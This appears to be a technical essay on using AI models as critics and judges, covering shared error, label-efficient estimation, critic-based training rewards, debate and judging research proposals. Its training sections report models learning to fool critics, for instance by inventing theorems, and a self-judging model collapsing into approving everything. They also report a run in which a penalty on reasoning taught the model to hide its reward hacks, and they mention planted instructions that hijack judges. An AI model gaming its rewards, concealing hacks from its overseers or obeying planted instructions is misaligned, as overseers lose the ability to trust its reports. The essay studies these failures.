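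*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the two models both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and about 2.2% if *ρ* = 0.26. The figure can't exceed 5%, which it reaches when the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts. The weaker model objects to 90% of the better model's false acceptances in the first case, 56% in the second and none in the third. The two error rates alone therefore don't show whether a second critic is worth having.

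Calculating any of this requires labels, so Gorbett and colleagues looked for a measure that doesn't. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with the same sentence using "larger", and asked each model about the two separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even without labels showing which. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

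Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim. Those 6 pairs prove that both models wrongly accept at least 6% of the false claims. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, for example by saying that sixty-one is larger and denying that it is smaller. These verdicts are wrong but consistent, so they look just like correct ones.

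Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts alone can't give a higher minimum for the rate of shared error. The only upper limit on that rate is the share of pairs in which the models accept a claim in common. If that share is 90%, the true rate of shared error could be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

They tested 15 open models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The pairs covered simple facts, questions about a passage (BoolQ), whether one text implies another (RTE), and whether a film review is positive (IMDB). The models tended to say yes too often, so they also raised the threshold for counting an answer as a yes. With that correction, two models that accepted a claim in common had accepted a false one in 8% to 37% of pairs on BoolQ, RTE and IMDB. Contradictions alone were enough to certify this in 2% to 11% of pairs. These figures are medians over model pairs for each dataset,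 so the often-quoted 37% and 11% are the highest dataset medians. On simple facts, the risk was below 3%.

The models answered yes or no without reasoning first, so critics that work through a problem may do better. They may also contradict themselves less, which would make this test weaker. A critic trained to treat opposite claims consistently can score close to zero even if it shares many errors with another critic, so a low score doesn't show that the two share few errors. The guarantee fails if the claims in a pair are both true or both false.

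Pairing models from different families helped less than people usually hope. The comparison used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some of the cross-family pairs contained weaker models, which hid part of the benefit. With that imbalance removed, pairing across families lowered joint acceptance by about one percentage point for the first kind of probe and not at all for the second.

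The gain was small because about half of the joint acceptance came from the formula's *p*₁*p*₂ term, which depends only on accuracy, and switching families reduced only part of the other half. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than checking which companies made the models.

Gorbett and colleagues also ran Dawid and Skene's method on the same claims. Two models can't share more errors than the better one makes, so their shared error should not exceed the smaller of their two estimated error rates. The measured shared error exceeded this limit in 132 of the 379 pairs judged from the models' own answers.

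### Ranking models without labels

Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which is better, and that can require much less. If a critic accepts a share *a* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and a model is correct with probability *p*, the critic accepts this share of the model's answers:

*f* + (*a* − *f*)*p*

This rises with *p* as long as *a* is greater than *f*. So if the critic has the same two rates for every model, the model with the larger share of accepted answers is more accurate, even if *a*, *f* and *p* are unknown. Suppose the critic accepts 42% of one model's answers and 60% of another's. The second model is more accurate whether the critic is perfect, which would make the models 42% and 60% accurate, or has *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, which would make them 20% and 50% accurate.

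*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions for recovering the ranking of models from right-or-wrong grades, assuming unlimited data. One critic is enough if its error rates are the same for every model and it is more likely to mark a correct answer right than an incorrect one. If critics have different error rates on their own answers, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two critics and four models, provided each critic's error rates are the same for all the other models.

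With three or more grades, these conditions no longer guarantee a correct ranking, however many critics there are. Suppose a critic marks proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, as DeepSeek's does. It gives these marks to 20%, 60% and 20% of model A's proofs, and to 36%, 24% and 40% of model B's. The average marks are 0.50 for A and 0.52 for B, so B is better if the marks are correct. If the critic is harsh and gives 0 to a fifth of the proofs that deserve 0.5, the true averages are 0.575 for A and 0.55 for B, so A is better. We can't tell from the marks alone whether the critic is accurate or harsh.

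Vossler and colleagues had two fairly weak critics, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, rank 19 models. On GPQA, the rankings from a statistical model built on these conditions had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ones, compared with 0.72 for averaging the critics' scores. On MMLU-Pro it did no better than averaging. The rankings were less certain on harder questions. On Omni-MATH, which was graded on three levels, only 56% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the model's true rank. Allowing for wide variation in the critics' behaviour between the ranked models raised that to 90%.

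The weak point is the requirement that error rates stay constant. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured *a* − *f* for the critic Mistral Large on answers from two models. On mathematics it was 0.40 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference that could be due to chance. On biology it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so the critic could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

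A critic that judges answers by solving the problem again can even rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose the critic solves 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A solves the same 80 plus 5 more, and model B solves the same 80 plus 15 more, so A is right on 85 and B on 95. Each question has only one wrong answer, so the critic also agrees with a model wherever both are wrong. That happens on 15 questions for A and 5 for B, so the critic scores A at 95% and B at 85%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this reversal always happens on two-option questions when the models being ranked solve everything the critic solves and more.

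### What a small labelled sample adds

Human labels on some of the answers make it possible to correct the critic's verdicts on the rest. One method labels enough correct and wrong answers to estimate *a* and *f*, then solves the acceptance formula for *p*:

estimated accuracy = (share accepted − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

If a critic accepts 90% of correct answers (*a* = 0.9), 30% of wrong answers (*f* = 0.3) and 42% of all answers, the model's accuracy is (0.42 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 20%. Dividing by *a* − *f* magnifies any error in *a* or *f*, especially when the critic is poor, because *a* and *f* are then close together.

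Prediction-powered inference instead takes the critic's average verdict on all the answers and subtracts its average error on a random labelled sample. If the critic accepts 60% of all the answers, and accepts 62% of the labelled sample when only 52% of the sample is correct, the estimated share of correct answers is 60 − 10 = 50%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and derive conditions under which prediction-powered inference has strictly less random error in large samples.

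The next table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, from 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts from the same critic. The figures come from the standard large-sample formulas. The last column assumes labels on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers.

| True accuracy of the model | Labels alone, no critic | Prediction-powered, best weighting | Correction with *a* and *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
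| 20% | ±5.5 | ±4.8 | ±12.1 |
| 50% | ±6.9 | ±5.5 | ±8.9 |
| 80% | ±5.5 | ±4.5 | ±8.4 |

With this critic, averaging the human labels alone would have given a better estimate than the correction formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out when the formula gives a better estimate than labels alone in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the critic is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, it must be right on more than about 85% of each, and the formula's advantage is then greatest when the model's accuracy is near 50%. None of the seven critics they tested on people's preferences between chatbots met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

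The formula is appealing because *a* and *f* might also hold for the next model, which would avoid labelling again. Fiedler tried this on the biology questions, but applying the same correction to both models gave an estimated difference between them that had the wrong sign, with high confidence.

Prediction-powered inference always gains something if the critic is informative, but the gain has a limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that using the critic multiplies the worth of each label by at most

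1 / (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between verdicts and true labels. They then prove that this factor is at most 2 when the critic's accuracy on the model's answers is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own accuracy. The theorem covers right-or-wrong labels and verdicts, labelled answers drawn uniformly at random, and any unbiased method that doesn't use the content of the questions. Under those conditions, 100 labels with a million verdicts are worth no more than 200 labels without them.

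The limit applies to the case people care about most, a new model that is better than the critics available to grade it. It doesn't apply when checking is much easier than solving. If the critic makes half as many mistakes as the model, the corresponding limit for prediction-powered inference is 4. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor went above 2 only when much stronger models judged Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below 2. The critic in the table is more accurate than the model in every row, so the theorem doesn't apply, but its factor is still only 1.3 to 1.6.

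Uncertainty about the critic's error rates limits these methods. If both rates were known exactly, adding verdicts would keep reducing the error in the estimated failure rate without any more labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the critic's two error rates together, but restricts each error rate to a plausible range based on the labelled sample. If a critic accepts 6 of 20 wrong answers, the method keeps the critic's false acceptance rate between about 21% and 43%.

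This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% on tests such as estimating how often a chatbot gives unsafe replies. Setting separate ranges for answers the critic judged with different levels of confidence cut it by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. Because this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, the largest reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. However, a range that misses the true rate biases the estimate, and each range is only meant to contain the true rate 75% of the time. The tests show that the method can still reduce error overall when there are few labels, but with many labels the bias from a fixed wrong bound would outweigh the benefit.

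### Choosing what to label

Checks that need no labels can help discard bad critics before experts spend time on them. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used such checks to screen critics for a dental hygiene tutor. They found truncated answers, and one critic whose reports of invented facts no other critic supported. They state that only independent expert grading can show whether the remaining critics are accurate.

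The labelled sample should be drawn at random from the answers the critic will judge. Unlike the sample in Google DeepMind's Erdős trial, it should include answers the critic rejected, because otherwise nobody can measure false rejections.

The sample must also include problems that are hard for the critic to judge, because its error rates on them can be very different. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three critics that judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on the web. The critics accepted 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of all runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but a sample of short runs would have greatly overestimated how often the critics accept long runs that succeed.

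A team can identify likely hard cases before labelling any answers, using length, subject, low confidence from the critic and disagreement between repeated attempts. It can then label a larger share of the hard cases, as long as it weights each label by the number of answers it represents. Suppose 800 answers are routine and 200 are hard, and the team labels 100 of each. Each routine label then represents 8 answers and each hard label represents 2. If the critic accepts 2 of the 20 wrong answers in the routine sample and 48 of the 60 in the hard one, the estimated false acceptance rate is (2 × 8 + 48 × 2) / (20 × 8 + 60 × 2) = 112/280, or 40%. Labelling only routine answers would have given an estimate of 10%, and pooling the labels without weights would have given 62.5%.

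The number of labels matters less than the number of wrong answers among the labeled ones, since only wrong answers can be falsely accepted. If the critic accepts 2 of 20 wrong answers, that is compatible with a true false-acceptance rate from about 1% to 32%. The critic would have to reject 59 out of 59 wrong answers to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. If a fifth of the model's answers are wrong, finding 59 wrong ones requires labeling about 300 randomly chosen answers, and more are needed if the critic accepts any of the wrong ones.

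Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 correct and 10 wrong answers and using the results to decide which kind to label next. They also say 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, but their example is a special case in which the critic accepts 30% of all answers and 30% of wrong ones. This implies that no answer is correct, so the lower end of the interval is zero. As the table shows, the interval for the same critic with 200 labels is much wider when some answers are correct.

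The team should fix the number of labels in advance. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, an evaluator recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every item. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs, so someone who stops when the result looks decisive will often be wrong. Intervals designed for repeated checking avoid this problem but are wider. The team should also label a fresh sample when the model being judged changes, since the same critic is less likely to catch a stronger model's errors.

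Sometimes experts can't label the hard answers, and the success rate is then best reported as a range. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, nobody could establish the critic's error rates for 20% of an agent's runs. Counting all of those runs as failures gave a success rate of 44.5%, and counting them all as successes gave 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the critic had the same error rates as on short runs gave 43.1%, which was below the range. If every question in a set is open, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 100%.

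## Using the critic's verdict as a training reward

Reinforcement learning can use a critic's verdict as its reward. The solver writes an answer, the critic accepts or rejects it, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. This needs no answer key, but it changes which answers the critic sees. The critic's error rates, measured on a random sample, apply to the answers the solver was writing at the time. As training continues, the wrong answers that the critic catches become rarer and the ones it misses become more common.

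### The precision limit

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, GRPO, which is widely used to train reasoning models. For a given question, let *π*₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, let *π*(*y*) be the same probability for the trained model, and let *r*(*y*) be 1 if the critic accepts *y* and 0 if it doesn't. Training then tries to maximise

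average reward − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*₀)

KL is the average of log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge, and *β* sets how much this costs. The best possible model is

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute *π*\* into the objective, which becomes *β* log *Z* − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*\*). Only the second term depends on *π*, and it costs nothing when *π* = *π*\*.

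The formula multiplies the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one by *e* to the power 1/*β*. It leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted answers unchanged, even if one is right and the other wrong. As *β* approaches zero, so does the probability of a rejected answer, and the trained model's accuracy approaches the critic's precision on the starting model's answers.

Suppose 5% of the starting model's answers are correct, and the critic accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Accepted correct answers then make up 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of all answers, and accepted wrong answers make up 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%. The limit is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is 4.5/9.25, or about 49%.

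| Penalty *β* | Answers the critic accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 5% |
| 1 | 22% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 46% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 49% |

In the bottom row, the critic approves nearly every answer, although more than half are wrong. For the limit to reach 90%, the critic would have to accept no more than about 0.5% of wrong answers. Asking the starting model repeatedly until the critic accepts an answer would also give 49% accuracy, without any training, and would take about 11 attempts on average. In this ideal case, training removes the need for repeated attempts but gives no more accuracy than filtering.

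The limit applies to each question separately, so pooled precision can be misleading, as it can for verifier gain. If the starting model is right 10% of the time on half the questions and never right on the rest, pooled precision is still 49%. But training raises accuracy to 67% on the first half and leaves it at zero on the second, for an average of 33%.

### Why real training can do worse

Without a penalty, every mixture of accepted answers earns the full reward. Maximizing the reward therefore does not determine how many of the model's answers are correct. That depends on which accepted answers training happens to reinforce.

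The calculation also assumes that a given answer always passes or always fails. Many critics give different verdicts on different runs, or give scores instead of verdicts, and then a small difference in average reward can determine which kind of answer the trained model mostly gives. Suppose correct answers make up 5% of the starting model's output and pass 90% of the time, while a rare kind of wrong answer makes up 0.1% and passes 99% of the time. At *β* = 0.01, the formula multiplies the ratio of these wrong answers to correct ones by *e*⁹, or about 8,100. The wrong answers, which were 50 times rarer than correct ones before training, therefore become about 160 times more common than them.

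If the critic usually accepts a rare kind of wrong answer, people are unlikely to notice before training. When that kind appears once in 1,000 answers, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. A training run that samples 80,000 answers will contain about 80 of them and reward nearly all.

Training also adjusts weights that the model uses for every question, so a trick that fools the critic on one question can spread to others. For example, the model might learn to cite theorems that don't exist, since Nie and colleagues found that even a multi-stage critic failed to catch invented references. The model can use this trick in any proof, but it has to learn to solve each kind of problem separately. If the trick spreads to most answers, the false acceptance rate measured before training is no longer a good estimate, and accuracy can fall below where it began.

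People can also fool critics on purpose. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on model judges, including planted instructions that make a judge choose the attacker's answer. Training can teach a solver to fool the critic without anyone intending it, because the solver tries many answers and training reinforces the ones the critic rewards.

### Majority vote as the reward

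*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which replaces the critic with the majority vote used in self-consistency. Each attempt that matches the model's most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Because this method needs no labels, the model can train on the same questions it has to answer.

*TTRL* reports that trained models can beat the majority vote that supplies their reward and come close to models trained on the true answers to the same questions. For a fixed vote, the precision limit is the share of questions where the majority is right. Trained models can exceed that share because the program takes a new vote as the model changes. Learning on one question can improve the model's answers to another, and sometimes turn a wrong majority there into a right one.

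Training can also make a model's answers worse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains votes each round. Suppose a wrong answer starts with 40% of the votes and the correct one with 30%, and each round doubles the odds of the majority answer. The wrong answer's share grows to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, while the correct answer's share falls to 8%. Each round, the model looks more certain and the average reward rises.

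*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. Either the model's most common answer is wrong, or there were too few samples to identify it. More sampling reduces only the second problem. If a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, a majority vote over three samples is wrong 35% of the time, and a vote over 65 samples is wrong about 5% of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, going from three samples to 65 raises the chance of a wrong result from 65% to about 95%.

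The proposed fixes mostly change which votes count. *Tool Verification* checks answers with an outside tool, which can overturn a popular mistake because the tool's result doesn't depend on which answer the model gives most often. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. That should remove many weak majorities, but it can't remove mistakes that have strong agreement. Ding found that on science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong in nearly half of the runs in which it was highly consistent. Voting among different models would help with mistakes that only one of them makes, but not with mistakes they share.

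*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a majority vote discards the minority answers, which may include the correct one. Its supporting theorem says that the vote can't carry more information about the true reward than the sampled answer does. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, and the same limit applies to any other reward calculated from the model's answers alone. The theorem therefore shows that a vote can lose information, but not that counting the same answers another way will identify the correct one.

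### Rewards from a checklist

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested critics as a source of reward on a task where they could measure the resulting harm. The prompts contained requirements that a program can check, such as using exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. During training, the solver's reward came only from language models. The team used the program to score the results on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 such prompts.

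A language model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The critic answered each question about the solver's response, and the reward was the fraction it answered yes to, so a response that met two of three requirements would earn 2/3. The solver was Command R7B, a small model from Cohere.

| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9 |
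| The starting model, kept fixed | 200 | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 500 | 84.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 500 | 85.0 |
| The checking program | 500 | 88.9 |
| The solver itself, changing as it trains | 400 | 55.1 |
| The solver itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |

With gpt-oss-120b as the critic, the solver gained 11.1 points, about three quarters of the 15.0 it gained from the program. That is a good result for a reward that uses no ground truth, but the requirements were simple and the critics were stronger models than the solver. Training did not improve the solver when the critic was a frozen copy of it.

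Dash and colleagues also had critics judge each answer as a whole, and their figures allow a rough check of the precision limit. On the starting model's answers, gpt-oss-20b accepted 47.7% of correct ones and 33.8% of wrong ones, while gpt-oss-120b accepted 55.2% and 29.1%. If 73.9% of those answers were correct, as on the benchmark, the two critics' precision was 80.0% and 84.3%. Solvers trained on the critics' verdicts scored 80.8 and 85.6. This close match may be partly luck, because the limit applies to each question separately, the training had no KL penalty, and the solvers were tested on new prompts.

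Splitting the judgment into a checklist raised the score from 80.8 to 84.2 with the weaker critic, but made almost no difference with the stronger one (85.0 against 85.6). The team explains that averaging several verdicts cancels some of their random errors, but giving partial credit also rewards answers that fail.

The worst result came from having the solver judge its own answers during training. A solver with a separate critic can raise its reward only by writing answers that the critic rates highly. When the same weights both solve and judge, training can also raise the reward by making the critic more lenient. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". Over 400 steps, the measured reward rose while the score fell by 19 points.

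As safeguards, they train the model as a critic while also training it as a solver. The critic training uses examples with known labels and some of the model's own recent answers. They also take up to eight votes on each checklist item, and when an answer fails overall, they penalise "yes" votes on the items that split the vote. The score rose to 77.0, a modest gain over 73.9. However, this version needs labels. It also ran for only 100 steps, so it isn't clear that it would have stayed stable for 400, the length of the run that collapsed.

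### A weak judge helped by a critic

A critic that is weaker than the solver might do better if another model pointed out where to look. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method based on this idea, called debate, in 2018. Two models argue in front of a judge, and each is meant to expose the other's mistakes so that the judge can reach a verdict it couldn't have reached alone.

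*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this as a way to label answers for training. A strong model solved a problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. The solver and critic then argued, and a weaker model gave the final verdict. Neither was assigned a position to defend, unlike in some earlier experiments.

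The team used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They used hidden tests and hidden grids to determine which answers were correct. The table shows the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, give the judge's precision, which sets the limit on accuracy under training.

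| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Errors, judge alone | Errors, one critique | Errors, full debate | Precision, judge alone | Precision, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 80% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37.0% | 20.0% | 19.3% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 21.7% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 80% | 89% |
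| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 16.7% | 18.0% | 16.9% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 25.1% | 22.6% | 22.4% | 82% | 79% |

Debate cut the errors of the first three judges by about half or more, but hardly helped the other two. Nearly all of the improvement came from a single critique. The argument afterwards changed few verdicts except with the smallest judge, where the changes didn't improve accuracy overall.

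Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate mainly stops judges from accepting wrong answers. This is true compared with their main baseline, "consultancy", in which the solver argues for its own answer and nobody replies, but less true compared with a judge who sees only the answer. In that second comparison, debate raised Opus 4.5's false acceptances from 16.0% to 18.5% of all verdicts, and the whole improvement came from false rejections, which fell from 21.0% to 0.8%. The consultancy results also show that persuasive text can mislead a judge. When Opus 4.5 read the solver's explanation as well as its answer, false acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

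A useful critique can lead the judge to a test that exposes an error. One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the solver's program ruled out only sums below *n*. Without the critique, the judge ran the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and passed the program. After the critic pointed to the lower bound, the judge tested *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program tried to build a tree even though the smallest possible sum is 5, and the judge rejected the program.

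Judges improved only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critique instead of just summarising it. The gpt-oss judge met neither condition. It did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program fails when *n* = 0, and the judge replied with a table in which it falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for *n* = 0.

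This pattern is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairings. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. For the larger Qwen pairing, a simpler prompt cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3 on a score that weighs correct and wrong answers equally.

The main remaining failure is that judges and critics accept the solver's interpretation of the problem. On the puzzles, this happened in 89–100% of the judges' false acceptances and 85–100% of the critics'. In one consultancy case, the solver claimed that a grid consisted of four copies of the input, some of them flipped. The judge checked the rows the solver had listed, found they matched the claim, and accepted an answer with 165 wrong cells. One of the training examples contradicted the claim, but the judge never checked the claim against that example. The critic was the same model as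 the solver, which probably made it more likely to accept the same mistaken interpretation. Another model, Claude Opus, classified these failures and no human checked its classifications, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

This failure matters especially in training, because a solver that presents wrong answers in a convincing frame will earn rewards for them, and training will reinforce the frame. Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of the labels but did not train a solver on them, so their study doesn't show how quickly that would happen.

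### Penalties on written reasoning

A reward can also apply to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Process reward models do this by scoring each step. This seems like a good way to discourage cheating, since models often write openly about the shortcuts they are taking. In October 2026, Google described a case in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

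Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) analyses a small training run that was not part of any released model. The model's shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of these hacks, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

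If those features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, rising from 11.2 to 45.9 (1.26 × 36.4). In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence comes from one small run and its comparison.

Whether to reward a model for its steps depends on what the steps are for. In a proof, the written argument is the product, so training that removes false steps improves it, provided the critic can notice them. Reasoning that leads up to an answer is also evidence of how the model reached that answer. Rewarding its wording can teach the model to write valid-looking steps without changing how it reaches the answer. A developer who wants to use the reasoning to catch cheating therefore has good reason to let a critic read it but keep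 the critic's verdict out of the reward.

### Replacing the critic during training

A critic that stays the same gives the solver a fixed target, and its blind spots stay the same too. One remedy is to update the critic as the answers change, as DeepSeek did when it retrained DeepSeekMath-V2's critic on newer proofs. *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about sound recordings.

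The model writes eight chains of reasoning for each question, and a copy of the model acts as the critic, comparing them in pairs. Each chain's reward is its average score over its comparisons, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The critic stays fixed for 200 steps, and then the current model replaces it. Keeping it fixed should make it harder for training to relax the standard from one step to the next, as happened in the collapse that Dash and colleagues saw. Comparing in pairs may also help, because a critic that leniently calls every pair a tie gives every chain the same 0.5 and so favours none. But the critic can still prefer the more persuasive of two wrong answers.

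On questions unlike those in training, accuracy kept rising when the critic was refreshed but levelled off when a fixed outside judge supplied the extra reward. The outside judge was a different model, so the lack of refreshing may not explain the whole difference. However, most of the gain also disappeared when the model's own critic was refreshed too rarely. On one benchmark, the model trained with this method scored 76.1%, compared with 74.6% for the same starting model trained on the answer key alone.

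The experiment used an answer key throughout. Correct final answers still earned a separate reward, and a new critic took over only if its accuracy on training questions had not dropped. The experiment therefore supports refreshing a critic that is used together with an answer key, but it doesn't show that refreshing would prevent drift without one. Yang and colleagues warn that a solver and its evaluator may adapt to each other while performance by any independent standard stalls or declines.

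The most dependable protection is to keep some ground-truth labels out of training and periodically score the solver against them. Detecting a large drop doesn't take many labels. For example, 100 labels from before training and 100 from after would usually be enough to detect a fall from 74% to 55%, like the one in the self-judging run. The reward rose during that run, so it would not have revealed the fall.

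## Judging work in which errors cannot be demonstrated

Suppose a model proposes a four-month study of whether attackers can exploit information that leaks from an AI monitoring system. A critic objects that the study's result wouldn't matter, because developers could hide the information. The critic can't support this objection with a counterexample or other demonstration of error. Research plans, legal essays and scholarly papers can contain plain mistakes, but much of what makes one better than another is a matter of judgement.

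A critic may have no standard to apply because the outcome isn't known yet. For example, nobody can be sure that an experiment will work until someone runs it. In other cases, experts read the same work and disagree, sometimes because one of them missed something. Some qualities, such as the importance of a question, have no agreed test, so experts could still disagree even when all the results are known.

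When experiments are practical to run, their results can serve as the standard. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight AI research problems, while the same coding agent did the programming each time. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). But the models didn't choose the problems, so the test doesn't show whether they can tell which problems are worth studying. Mahajan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that ability in *TastyBench* by having models predict from summaries how fast papers would gather citations. The models did badly, though the team suspects that citations are a flawed measure of a project's worth.

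### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' preferences as the standard instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research to answer 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

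The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Guessing would match about 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when the researcher was confident afterwards, and that result is based on just 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, each labelled with that researcher's preference.

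Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing, with the lowest at about 41%.

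With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score would have to be under about 40% to be clearly below chance. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about half the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is weak evidence that the 60% wasn't luck. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is larger than its margin of error, which is about 13 points if the pairs are independent. But they aren't fully independent, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs. Misjudging one of those could lower a model's score by up to 11 points. The results suggest that models judged these proposals worse than researchers did, but the set is too small to rank the models.

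A model can do worse than guessing if it consistently judges by a criterion that the researchers don't use. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. The team told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

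SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of 1,099 real research proposals, with labels derived from reviewers' comments. More items will reduce the sampling error, but the labels still depend on the reviewers.

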